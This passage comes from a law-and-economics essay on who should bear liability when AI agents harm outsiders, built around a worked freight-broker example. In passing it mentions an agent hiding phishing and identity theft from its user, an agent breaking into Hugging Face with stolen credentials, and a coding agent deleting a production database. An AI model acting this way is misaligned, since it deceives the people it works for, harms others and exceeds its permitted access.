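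Setting the negligence standard too high does less damage than one might expect. If the court demanded the $6,000 checks, the broker would still use the $3,000 checks and pay $2,000 in expected damages, because the total of $5,000 a batch is less than the cost of complying. It would run three batches. Shavell notes that injurers in this position are in effect strictly liable. He also shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, the best negligence standard requires somewhat more care than would otherwise be ideal, because the extra expense discourages some of the activity that negligence cannot otherwise restrain.

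Strict liability also encourages precautions that courts cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Courts cannot make this part of due care because nobody can prove afterwards how often the driver looked. A negligence rule therefore gives the driver no reason to look more often, but strict liability does, because each glance reduces the damages he expects to pay.

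The broker's equivalent might be how attentively its employee reads the sampled messages. Suppose that for another $500 a batch the employee can read more slowly, which cuts the chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent and prevents $1,000 of expected harm per batch. The records would show only that the employee opened and approved each message, so under negligence the broker saves the $500. Under strict liability it spends the money. It still runs three batches, but total expected harm is now $3,000, compared with $8,000 under negligence. In this version strict liability makes the agent safer as well as scarcer, with $3,000 of the $5,000 reduction coming from better checking and $2,000 from dropping the fourth batch.

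How often this happens with agents is an empirical question, but it may happen less than with drivers because agents can leave logs. A court could see which systems the broker's agent had access to, which messages it sent without approval and how many test orders it got wrong before the broker put it to work. The court would find it much harder to see whether a human reviewer was paying attention, or which tests the broker could have run but didn't. Some settings are visible but hard to judge. If an agent asks for help whenever it is less than 90 percent sure, a court can read that number in the configuration without knowing whether it should have been 95. Shavell argues that negligence controls precautions like this poorly because the right level is hard to calculate.

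### Can running an agent be careless in itself?

The model also assumes that courts consider only care, not activity. Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, disagree about whether this is true for AI. They already disagreed about tort law's role in 2024, when Ramakrishnan and two co-authors called it a gap-filler until proper regulation arrives, and Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that it should have the main role. Their 2026 disagreement is narrower and concerns what a court can do about an AI system that nobody knows how to make safe.

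Weil compares AI cases to road accidents. When an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts in AI cases to ask whether the company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone understands about making it safe.

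Weil goes further in a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes and criticises in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In those cases, the company did not fail to take any reasonable precaution, so "negligence doctrine has no purchase."

Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about the law. Releasing a model despite a substantial risk that it will behave dangerously can be described as too much of an activity or, equally, as carelessness in developing and releasing models, and he finds the second description more natural. Either way, courts have said that it can be negligent to do something that nobody can do safely enough. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should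 know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

These cases show that the principle exists but suggest that it is hard to satisfy. The cricket club won because the risk of hitting anybody was so small. A drug too harmful for anyone is an extreme example, and most AI agents are useful to somebody. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes dismiss claims of this kind because they doubt their own competence or defer to social norms. He agrees that few judges would let a jury hold a truck driver liable for choosing a longer route because it was prettier. He thinks AI is different because society tolerates the ordinary risks of driving but does not similarly tolerate releasing a system that might do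 something dreadful.

He is persuasive about juries. Under California's standard instructions, jurors decide whether the defendant did something that a reasonably careful person would not have done. The instructions do not distinguish between care and activity. A company that told jurors its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent would invite them to ask why it had released the model, and perhaps to award punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defence. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release.

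But that last observation also supports Weil. If developers defend themselves by describing their tests, trials will tend to focus on how good those tests were, as he predicts. Ramakrishnan has shown that a court may consider the decision to release a model, but neither writer can yet cite a final judgment against an AI developer that did everything else properly.

### Autonomy, permissions and the number of tasks

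Both men are mainly concerned with developers, who decide whether to release a model. A deployer decides how much freedom to give its agent, what the agent can access and how much work it does. Negligence law covers some of these choices much more than others.

An agent's autonomy looks like a matter of care, at least where a human could approve each step. In the broker's case, a court can ask whether having a person confirm each release of refrigerated goods would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. Herbosch (2025) defends negligence for deployers along these lines in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*. On this view, the deployer must choose an agent that suits the task, supervise it diligently, and rely on its output only when that is reasonable. Herbosch gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI tool knowing its error rate, and thinks it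 makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable.

Ramakrishnan's argument may work even better against deployers than against developers, because a deployer usually has an obvious alternative. The exporter's lawyer can argue that a careful broker would have had a dispatcher handle the salmon and left the bricks to the agent, without having to argue that the broker should have done less business. Her claim is then that using the agent was a careless way to arrange freight, and courts often compare methods.

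Permissions are even easier for a court to judge when the agent does not need them. Giving it access to the cold store's payment system for no reason is careless, and removing that access has almost no downside. But the agent has to be able to tell the cold store which pallets to release, because that is its job. Without that permission, it could not be used for the job, so the court would again be deciding whether to allow the activity.

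Weil is right about the number of tasks. A court is unlikely to find that the broker was careful with its first three batches but negligent in running a fourth. The agent's logs would show exactly how many tasks it did, a count nobody has for a driver's trips. But they would not show that the fourth batch was worth only $4,000 to the broker. A court that asked whether it was reasonable to use the agent at all would compare the four batches' total value of $30,000 with $20,000 of checks and expected harm, and say yes. Herbosch, who rejects strict liability for deployers, also accepts that negligence may fail to limit excessive activity.

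The broader question does help when using an agent does more harm than good overall. In the version of the example where checks work badly, four batches are worth $30,000 and cost society $36,000. If a court held that using such an agent was careless in itself, the broker would have to pay for every accident, however well it checked the messages. It would then keep the first batch and drop the rest, as it would under strict liability. Negligence can therefore prevent the most excessive use if courts are willing to follow Ramakrishnan, but it cannot fine-tune the amount of use.

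For some uses, the deployer controls hardly anything except how often to use the agent. Weil imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that the user could not prevent or discover it with reasonable care. Strict deployer liability could discourage people from giving such open-ended instructions, but it would not make the agent more honest when they did. Under Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill that Weil helped design, the developer would pay for harm like this if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

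The argument that strict liability curbs excessive use is in tension with the requirement that an abnormally dangerous activity be uncommon. Shavell (2018) calls that requirement a serious mistake of policy because it exempts every common dangerous activity from strict liability. As more companies use agents, strict liability will have more activity to restrain, but judges will have less reason under this test to impose it.

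Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects to strict liability for all AI because AI activities differ too much from one another. An AI treadmill, for example, is less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. This objection is weaker than it sounds when applied to activity levels, because payments under strict liability depend on the harm caused. The owner of a gym full of harmless treadmills would pay for few accidents and would have little reason to remove any. Henderson makes a stronger point in praising the flexibility of negligence, which lets courts consider circumstances that a single rule ignores.

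### When victims can also take care

Victims can sometimes reduce the risk themselves, though the discussion so far has assumed they can't. The salmon exporter could perhaps have put large coloured labels on its pallets, and a company with a website can keep its software up to date.

If strict liability guarantees full compensation, the exporter has no financial reason to buy labels. The standard legal answer is the defence of contributory negligence, under which a victim who failed to take due care cannot recover damages. Shavell shows that with this defence both sides take the right care, as they do under negligence. But courts must then work out what the victim should have done, so strict liability loses part of its main practical advantage, which was that nobody had to calculate due care.

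Neither rule leads both sides to choose the right level of activity. Under strict liability with the defence, an exporter that labels its pallets is compensated for every accident, so it has no reason to send fewer of them through stores where agents give the orders. Under negligence, the exporter bears the remaining losses and limits its exposure sensibly, but the broker runs too many batches. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the harm done can get both sides' care and activity right. Each side would have to bear the whole loss to choose the right activity level, but they can't both do so when damages paid by one go to the other. A tax could solve this problem. If the broker faced a negligence rule and also paid the state $2,000 for every batch, it would stop at three, and the exporter would still have reason to be careful about where it kept its fish.

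Without such a tax, the better rule depends on whose activity it is more important to reduce, and for most harm that agents do to outsiders, that is the deployer's. An exporter cannot sensibly avoid brokers whose methods it knows nothing about, and society would gain little if companies protected themselves from rogue agents by staying off the internet. The precautions that outsiders take still matter, however. If OpenAI had been strictly liable for the break-in at Hugging Face, subject to this defence, the two companies might still have argued about security. It would have been hard to blame Hugging Face for a vulnerability that nobody had known about, but there might have been more room to argue over the stolen credentials that OpenAI's agent also used.

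## Does liability on the deployer reach the developer?

Strict deployer liability reaches the developer only indirectly. A deployer that must pay for accidents has reason to pay more for a safer agent, which gives developers a reason to build one. This works if deployers can tell which agents are safer. If they can't, the developer would have to agree to share their losses, but the standard contracts of 2025 and 2026 mostly put those losses on the deployer.

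### Who can prevent what?

So far the freight broker has taken all the precautions, but the developer's choices also affect how often salmon ends up in the wrong truck. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), the developers of the most powerful models have exclusive control over design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) point out that the deployer decides when to use a system and can oversee it in real situations. They expect control to shift towards developers as systems become more autonomous.

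| Precaution | Who controls it | What it could mean for the broker's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Teaching the agent to compare reference numbers digit by digit |
| Testing before release | Developer | Trying it on thousands of nearly identical consignments |
| Built-in limits | Developer | Making it stop and ask when two references differ by one digit |
| Choice of task | Deployer | Giving it timber but not salmon |
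| Permissions | Deployer | Letting it release pallets but not make payments |
| Spending caps | Deployer | Limiting the freight charges it can agree to in a day |
| Human review | Deployer | Having an employee read a sample of its messages |

Some of the deployer's precautions depend on the developer. A spending cap is useless if the agent can ignore it, and an employee can review messages only if the agent keeps a record of them. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which considers agents that act through people's online accounts, would therefore hold the agent's provider responsible for missing logs, ignored limits and actions outside the agent's authority. The account holder would be responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings.

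Strict deployer liability directly affects the precautions that the deployer controls, but the developer's precautions are harder to influence this way. Gabison and Xian note that users may find it hard to spot a defect in an agent, and may be unable to repair it even if they do.

### Paying for a $500 fix

Suppose the developer can retrain the broker's agent to handle similar reference numbers better. Retraining costs the developer $500 a batch and lowers the risk of an accident by one percentage point, whether or not the broker checks messages. If the broker does its usual $3,000 checks, retraining cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, which prevents $1,000 of expected harm.

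A strictly liable broker would pay up to $1,000 more per batch for the fixed agent, and the developer would profit at any price above $500. If they agree on $700, each batch costs the broker $4,700 in checks, extra fees and expected damages. The broker still runs three batches, because the fourth is worth only $4,000. Society gains $1,500 a month from the fix.

Under negligence, a broker that carries out the $3,000 checks has no reason to pay for the fix, unless a court treats the choice of agent as part of due care. Herbosch thinks a doctor could be negligent for using an outdated AI agent when better ones are available, even if the outdated agent generally outperforms human doctors.

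*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) shows when it is enough to hold the customer liable for harm involving products such as guns and lawnmowers. In its model, a manufacturer in a competitive market spends s per unit on safety and charges a price that just covers that spending. The customer spends x on care. An accident does harm h to an outsider, and its probability, p(s, x), falls as either the manufacturer or the customer spends more.

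If the customer is liable, each unit costs the customer

s + x + p(s, x)h

This is also what the unit costs society, so the customer chooses the right levels of care and activity, as in Shavell's model, and also buys a product with the right safety features. Making the manufacturer liable as well would add nothing. But this holds only if customers can pay for the harm they cause and can tell how safe a product is before they buy it.

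Hay and Spier's basic model supports making the manufacturer pay whatever damages customers cannot. They also show how this can go wrong when customers differ. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and none of its customers could pay damages. Ninety-nine percent of them do no harm and value the product at $12.99. The other 1 percent each do $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. Everyone should have the product, because even the harmful customers value it at a cent more than the $310 total of production cost and harm.

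Without manufacturer liability, the price is $10 and everyone buys. If the manufacturer must pay for the harm, it has to recover an average of $3 per customer, so the price rises to $13 and the harmless customers leave. Only the harmful customers are left, so the price then rises to $310. Liability on deployers that can pay avoids this problem, because a careful broker does not have to cover a careless one's accidents through the price of the agent.

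An AI developer may know more about its customers than a gun manufacturer does. OpenAI, for example, measures how much its business customers use its services in order to bill them. But a developer can know how much work an agent does without knowing what kind of work it is, such as whether the agent is moving bricks or salmon.

### When the customer cannot see the fix

Suppose two developers sell agents that look the same, but only one has made the fix. The broker runs 36 batches a year. Its chance of a year without accidents is about 70 percent with the fixed agent and about 48 percent with the other, so a year without accidents is weak evidence of which agent it has. A developer with 1,000 such customers would see the difference much faster, because the fix would cut accidents from about 60 a month to 30.

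The broker's own tests may also go out of date. Under its business agreement, OpenAI may update its services periodically, and it promises to notify customers if an update materially reduces functionality. An update that raised the risk of misdirected salmon from 1 percent to 2 percent might not count as a material reduction.

If the broker cannot tell a fixed agent from an unfixed one, a developer that spends $500 on the fix gets the same price as one that only says it did, so it has no reason to spend the money. A broker that understands this will pay only what an unfixed agent is worth, even though both companies would be better off with the fix.

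*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses liability using a model in which an expert, such as a doctor or a lawyer, chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option does harm h to somebody else if conditions turn out bad, which happens with probability q. An AI system recommends one of the options. Its recommendation is sound with a probability that the paper calls its accuracy, and is otherwise no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the recommendation, and the check catches a faulty one with probability m. The developer can spend money to improve accuracy, but the expert cannot see how much.

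If the expert is liable, she checks the right amount and makes the right choices. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because the price depends on how accurate she believes the system is, and spending she can't see doesn't change that belief. If she could see the system's accuracy, holding only her liable would also make the developer invest the right amount, which agrees with Hay and Spier.

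If the developer is liable instead, it does invest, though less than it should. For example, the harm might be $100,000 and the chance of bad conditions 30 percent. A faulty system recommends the risky option half the time, so without checks it leads to harm in half of the cases where conditions are bad. One more percentage point of accuracy therefore saves the developer $150 per decision. If the expert's checks catch 80 percent of faulty recommendations, the saving falls to $30. Better human checking can thus lead the developer to build a less accurate system.

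Liability on the developer also distorts the expert's behaviour. She usually checks less when somebody else will pay, although concern for her reputation can make her check more than she should. Making her liable is therefore better only if it gets her to check, and only when the system is moderately accurate, because a very poor system is not worth using for risky work and a very good one is not worth checking. Once systems are good enough, liability on the developer does better. It also does better whenever the risky option would be worth taking even without advice, because the expert then makes the same choices under either rule.

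De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer pay if the expert checked, and the expert pay if she did not. Under this rule, the expert checks too much. The rule also fails once the system is so good that nobody checks it, because the developer then escapes liability and stops investing.

In the broker's case, these results suggest that strict deployer liability is most useful while somebody still needs to read the agent's messages. But the model covers advice on a single decision, whereas the broker's agent acts thousands of times and an employee reads only a sample of its messages. The prediction that the developer will invest nothing is also too strong, because it assumes that only liability can reward hidden investment, and real developers also have reputations to protect. Underinvestment should be worst for rare accidents, because customers can easily notice that an agent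 is slow or expensive but may never find out that it was unusually likely to spoil somebody else's fish.

Customers can also be overconfident. Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, find that strict liability on the user gives the manufacturer the right incentive to invest if the user judges the system's accuracy correctly. If she overestimates it, the manufacturer can invest too little. A broker that thinks the unfixed agent already has a 1 percent risk will see no benefit in the fix. Strict liability on the manufacturer instead removes the user's reason to exercise her own judgement. Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that a negligence rule setting a minimum quality for the system would generally solve both problems, if courts could apply it.

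### The deployer's own losses

Developers already face some pressure from customers who are harmed by the agents they use. Herbosch distinguishes these customers, who chose to rely on an agent, from outsiders who had no choice. PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its production database, had good reason to be more careful about its next agent even without a new liability rule. Where customers understand the risks, Herbosch thinks the law need only ensure that developers give them good information, because they will then take care and favour agents that perform well.

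His examples of people without a choice include a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car and a patient whose doctor uses an AI agent without telling her. He wants such people to have claims against both the developer and the deployer.

Strict deployer liability would turn an outsider's loss into the deployer's own. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, an expert who suffers all the harm herself behaves exactly like one who must compensate somebody else. A useful test of whether strict deployer liability would influence developers is therefore whether they already fix the faults that hurt deployers. If deployers can't get a developer to stop its agent deleting their databases, making them liable for harm to outsiders is unlikely to give them much more influence over the developer.

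Herbosch doubts that customers can put enough pressure on developers when systems are complex. A developer that cannot predict what its agent will do cannot tell customers all they need to know. For highly complex applications such as autonomous vehicles, he would probably make the developer strictly liable even to its own customers, but reduce what it owes if the customer was careless.

### Sharing the loss by contract

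A contract could avoid the problem of hidden quality. The developer could give the broker a warranty, a promise that the agent meets a certain standard, or an indemnity, a promise to cover the broker's losses. With a full indemnity, the broker would not need to know whether the developer had fixed the agent. The developer would fix it because spending $500 would save it $1,000 in expected payments.

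A full indemnity would also remove the broker's reason to check messages. An unchecked batch has a 9 percent chance of an accident even with the fix, so the developer would have to charge at least $9,500 a batch to cover its costs. The broker would then run only the first batch, which is worth $12,000, and that batch would be far more dangerous than before.

A partial indemnity can work better by making both precautions worth taking. If the developer covers 60 percent of each loss, the fix costs it $500 and saves it $600. The broker still bears $40,000 of each accident, so its $3,000 checks save it $3,200. But if the developer covers less than 50 percent, it will not make the fix, and if it covers more than 62.5 percent, the broker will not make the checks.

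Buiten and colleagues explain why it matters whether one precaution can replace another. Slower reading by the broker's employee, at $500 a batch, would also cut the risk to 1 percent. If slower reading catches the same mistakes that the fix would prevent, only one is worth paying for. If the developer could make the fix for $50 instead of $500, and the two companies could bargain easily, they would agree on the fix and have the developer take on the risk, even if the law initially put it on the broker.

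Contracts are less helpful when an accident can be prevented only if both parties take care, because the more of the loss the developer takes on, the less reason the broker has to prevent it. In Buiten and colleagues' example, carelessness by either party raises the chance of a €1 million accident from 3 percent to 5 percent. Care by each party is worth €20,000 to society, but only €10,000 to a party that bears half the loss. They calculate that each party should pay €400,000 when an accident follows from a lack of care, but a court would need to know both probabilities to set that amount. The broker's 60 percent indemnity avoids this problem because the broker's checks prevent so much more harm than they cost that it makes them even while bearing less than half the loss.

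Gabison and Xian appeal to the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement whoever the law makes liable at first. They would let the parties divide the risk by contract once courts and legislators have made clear who owes what. Herbosch is more sceptical, noting that experiments have not adequately confirmed the theorem and that AI's unpredictability makes such bargains harder.

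Developers can also pass the costs on to their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a case in which making the model provider liable leaves investment in safety unchanged, and the provider just raises the fees it charges the companies using its model.

Having few suppliers need not prevent investment. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a single developer invests the right amount if customers can see the result, because it can charge them for the improvement. Hay and Spier are more cautious and say that the price changes caused by liability may be inefficient without strong competition. The contract may be a bigger problem for a small broker, which has little hope of negotiating an indemnity if it has no other supplier to turn to.

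### What do developers' contracts say?

The Future of Life Institute claims that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. It offers no figures, and it is campaigning for a law that would void such contracts. But the published terms of two leading developers support much of this claim.

ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, summarises Anthropic's standard commercial terms in *Limitation of Liability Cap*. Anthropic's total liability to a customer cannot exceed what the customer paid it in the previous twelve months, and neither side is liable to the other for indirect losses such as lost profits or lost data. ConductAtlas reports such clauses on 285 of 352 platforms.

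Suppose the broker pays its developer $400 a month under a similar contract. The broker could recover at most $4,800, and only if it had grounds for a claim. The $500 fix would save the developer at most $48 a batch in payments to the broker. The cap would have to be more than $50,000 for those savings to justify the fix.

The cap does not bind the salmon exporter, who never signed the contract. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that contracts divide losses between the deployer and the provider, but not with the person harmed. The exporter could sue the developer directly if it had legal grounds. However, ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI's business terms make customers cover third-party claims arising from their use of its services, including OpenAI's legal costs. So if the broker's agent used an OpenAI model and the exporter won damages from OpenAI,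 the broker might have to pay them. Whether a court would enforce such a clause depends on where the case is heard.

OpenAI has also introduced terms for users of its autonomous agents, called Dots. According to ConductAtlas, the terms recorded on 30 September 2026 require users to give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor the agents. They also make users liable for transactions the agents make on their behalf. Under terms like these, the man whose agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship while he slept would have had trouble making the developer pay.

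OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* are even more one-sided. They limit OpenAI's total liability to $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify OpenAI. These merchants are not deploying agents, but the terms show how little a large AI company may offer a smaller business.

Developers accept more of the liability for intellectual property claims. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, OpenAI indemnifies customers who build its models into their own software against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic* describes a similar promise to businesses that follow Anthropic's terms. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's promise of this kind in 2023 may have encouraged customers to use its AI and given Microsoft more reason to avoid infringement.

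These indemnities show that developers will sometimes accept a customer's risk, but with conditions. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI's does not apply if, for example, the customer has disabled safety features or modified the output. An indemnity for accidents would need similar conditions to keep the customer careful. It would also be harder to price because, as Gabison and Xian observe, providers cannot anticipate everything customers will do with their agents. A developer can investigate the copyright status of its own training data, but it may not know that a broker is using its agent to move salmon.

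Strict deployer liability might itself lead developers to offer deployers better terms. Deployers accepted the current terms under laws that usually don't hold them liable if they were careful, so the broker has had little reason to ask for protection against claims for spoiled fish. It would have more reason if it owed $100,000 after every accident. A developer that knew its agent was safer than its competitors' could then attract customers by offering to cover part of the loss, even if they couldn't check the agent themselves.

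## What happens when the deployer cannot pay?

Under either strict liability or negligence, a deployer that cannot pay for the harm its agent does has too little reason to prevent it. Strict liability also gives richer companies a reason to hand risky work to such deployers. Studies of polluting industries find signs of this kind of outsourcing, although one also finds that strict liability reduced harm overall.

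A deployer is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the harm it may cause. So far we have assumed that the freight broker can pay for any load it spoils. If the broker has only $25,000, the salmon exporter can win a $100,000 judgment and collect at most a quarter of it.

### A broker with $25,000

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, added limited assets to the economic model of accidents. An injurer whose assets, w, are smaller than the harm, h, cannot lose more than w. If it has $30,000, an accident that costs somebody else $100,000 is no worse for it than one that costs $30,000. Under strict liability it therefore chooses the level of care, x, that minimizes

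x + p(x)w

An injurer that could pay in full would minimize x + p(x)h, its spending on care plus the expected harm. A poorer injurer can lose only its wealth, w, which is smaller than h. Each dollar of care therefore saves it less, so it stops spending sooner, and if it is poor enough, it takes no care at all. It also does too much of the activity, because it ignores the harm it won't pay for. In Shavell's hypothetical example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only the $100 million.

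As before, an unchecked batch has a 10 percent chance of a $100,000 accident, and the $3,000 checks cut that chance to 2 percent. If the broker stands to lose w in an accident, the checks save it 8 percent of w on average, so they cover their cost only if w is at least $37,500.

With $25,000, the broker expects an unchecked batch to cost it $2,500 and a checked one $3,500, so it doesn't check. It runs the four batches worth $4,000 or more and drops only the fifth, worth $2,000. The four batches bring in $30,000 and cause $40,000 of expected harm, so society loses $10,000, whereas a strictly liable broker that could pay in full would produce a gain of $11,000. Expected harm is still $10 a task, the same as without liability, so strict liability has made this broker's agent no safer and only slightly scarcer.

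Even that is slightly optimistic, because the broker can lose its $25,000 only once. A fifth batch adds to its losses only if the first four caused no accident, so its real expected cost is about $1,640, and the broker would run it too.

If bankruptcy would end years of future profits for a broker, w should include those profits, and the broker may be more careful than its accounts suggest. Debt reduces w. If a broker owns $200,000 of equipment but has pledged all of it to a bank, the bank gets paid before the exporter does.

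Poor deployers also have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. Shavell points out that if a firm with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses the firm would never have borne.

### Why negligence works on slightly poorer firms

Under negligence, the $3,000 checks free the broker from liability, so they save it 10 percent of w, rather than the 8 percent they save under strict liability, and they pay for themselves once it has $30,000. Shavell thinks negligence works better than strict liability when injurers are poor because taking care removes their liability altogether, instead of only making them less likely to have to pay.

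| Broker's assets | Strict liability | Net result for society | Negligence | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5 unchecked batches | −$18,000 | 5 unchecked batches | −$18,000 |
| $25,000 | 4 unchecked batches | −$10,000 | 4 unchecked batches | −$10,000 |
| $35,000 | 4 unchecked batches | −$10,000 | 4 checked batches | $10,000 |
| $45,000 | 4 checked batches | $10,000 | 4 checked batches | $10,000 |
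| $100,000 | 3 checked batches | $11,000 | 4 checked batches | $10,000 |

Strict liability does better than negligence only if the broker has more than $50,000, because a broker with less still finds the fourth batch worth running. Above $50,000, strict liability is better by $1,000 a month. When the broker has between $30,000 and $37,500, negligence is better by $20,000 a month, so strict liability's losses on even a few such brokers could outweigh its gains on many richer ones.

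The range also grows when checks work badly. If the $3,000 checks cut the chance of an accident only to 6 percent, a strictly liable broker will buy them only if it has at least $75,000. Under negligence, it still needs only $30,000. This is a problem for supporters of strict liability, because limiting the activity matters most for agents whose mistakes are hard to catch.

Ramakrishnan uses the same reasoning to argue against strict liability for catastrophes. In one of his examples, an AI developer has $5 billion of assets and a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

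| Safety regime | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to the company under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would want the comprehensive regime, but a strictly liable company buys the basic one. Upgrading from basic to advanced would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but it costs the company $40 million and reduces its own expected losses by only $25 million.

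Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give the company a significant incentive to adopt the two more expensive regimes, but his figures support this only for the advanced regime. If courts required that regime, the company could comply for $50 million, which is less than the $60 million it would expect to lose by adopting the basic regime and being negligent. If courts required the comprehensive regime, the company would not spend the $200 million needed to avoid that $60 million loss. It would need about $30 billion of assets before complying made financial sense, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. A court dealing with a $5 billion company might therefore get more safety by requiring the advanced regime, even if the comprehensive one is ideal.

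He also argues that negligence liability helps a company's general counsel, its chief lawyer, persuade the board to support good testing and safeguards, because these offer some protection from ruin. Under strict liability, the lawyer can't make that argument once a possible disaster would cost more than the company's assets. This is plausible for a large AI company, but a broker with $25,000 probably has no general counsel, and its owner may know very little about what a court would expect.

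### When courts and victims make mistakes

The comparison so far assumes that a careless broker always pays what it can and a careful one never pays, but some victims will fail to prove carelessness. If the exporter can prove it only half the time, an unchecked batch costs the broker an average of 5 percent of w, so the broker will not buy the checks unless it has $60,000. Under strict liability, it still needs only $37,500 for the checks to be worth buying.

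In the freight example, negligence reaches poorer firms than strict liability does only if victims can prove carelessness in more than four cases out of five. That is hard while courts are still working out what due care with an AI agent is. Ramakrishnan would make proof easier by letting juries infer carelessness when a model malfunctions egregiously, though the company could still show that it was careful. But that might not help the exporter, since confusing two reference numbers is not very egregious.

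Courts can also set the standard too high, for example by requiring the $6,000 checks, and this does more damage when deployers are poor. A rich broker would still do the $3,000 checks. A broker with $35,000 would stop checking altogether, because that costs it $3,500 a batch, compared with $3,700 if it reads a sample and $6,000 if it complies.

Legal costs can also deter victims from suing. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, assume that the injurer's own legal fees come out of its assets before the victim gets anything. If a case would cost the broker $10,000 and the exporter $15,000, the exporter gains nothing by suing a broker with $25,000, because only $15,000 would be left to collect. A broker that knows this will take no care under either rule.

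### When a firm near bankruptcy takes too much care

Shavell treats care as effort, such as paying attention, so taking care does not reduce the money available for damages. But a company usually pays for care with money that could otherwise go to damages. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) shows that, in this case, a strictly liable injurer that might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little.

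In Miceli and Segerson's simplified version of his model, the injurer minimizes

x + p(x)(w − x)

A dollar spent on care is a dollar the victim cannot collect after an accident. If the injurer's assets don't cover the harm, it would have lost that dollar in the accident anyway, so each dollar of care has an expected cost of only 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of an accident at care level x. This discount can outweigh the weaker incentive to take care that comes from limited assets, especially when accidents are likely and the injurer can pay for most of the harm.

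Suppose a company with $90,000 wants an agent to move a warehouse's records to a new system. After $10,000 of testing, the agent has a 50 percent chance of causing outsiders $100,000 of harm. Another $20,000 of testing would cut that chance to 31 percent, preventing $19,000 of expected harm, which is $1,000 less than the testing costs. The company would still buy the extra testing because it lowers the company's own expected cost. If it stops at $10,000, it has $80,000 left to lose and a total expected cost of $50,000. If it spends $30,000, it has $60,000 left to lose and a total expected cost of $48,600.

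Hardly anybody would run an agent at those odds. For the freight broker, whose accidents are much rarer, Beard's effect only lowers the assets needed to make checks worth buying under strict liability from $37,500 to $36,750, so a broker with $25,000 still buys none. Beard's result is a good reason not to assume that richer deployers are always more careful, but it offers little reassurance about the poorest.

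A deployer's inability to pay complicates the comparison between strict liability and negligence. A later paper than Shavell's, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence if care costs money, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. Miceli and Segerson still favour negligence because they find it leads injurers to take the right amount of care over a wider range of wealth. These findings may be compatible, since strict liability sometimes leads injurers to take more than the right amount of care.

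### How strict liability could move agents to poorer firms

Strict liability might also change who deploys agents. A broker that can pay in full expects each batch to cost $5,000. A broker with only $25,000 expects the same batch to cost $2,500, because it skips the checks and would go bankrupt after an accident. The poorer broker could win customers by charging less.

Poor brokers have this advantage under negligence too, but a much smaller one. A rich broker that takes due care pays $3,000 a batch, $500 more than the poor one. Strict liability raises the difference to $2,500, because the rich broker must also pay for the accidents that still happen despite careful checking, while the poor broker cannot pay for most of its own.

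The rich broker could keep the business by hiring the poor one as a contractor. Suppose finding and managing a contractor costs $1,000 a batch. Under negligence, the rich broker would do the work itself for $3,000 rather than pay $3,500 to contract it out. Under strict liability, doing the work itself would cost $5,000, so it would use the contractor. Total expected harm would rise from $8,000 for four checked batches to $40,000 for four unchecked ones, so strict liability would make the agents five times as dangerous without making them scarcer.

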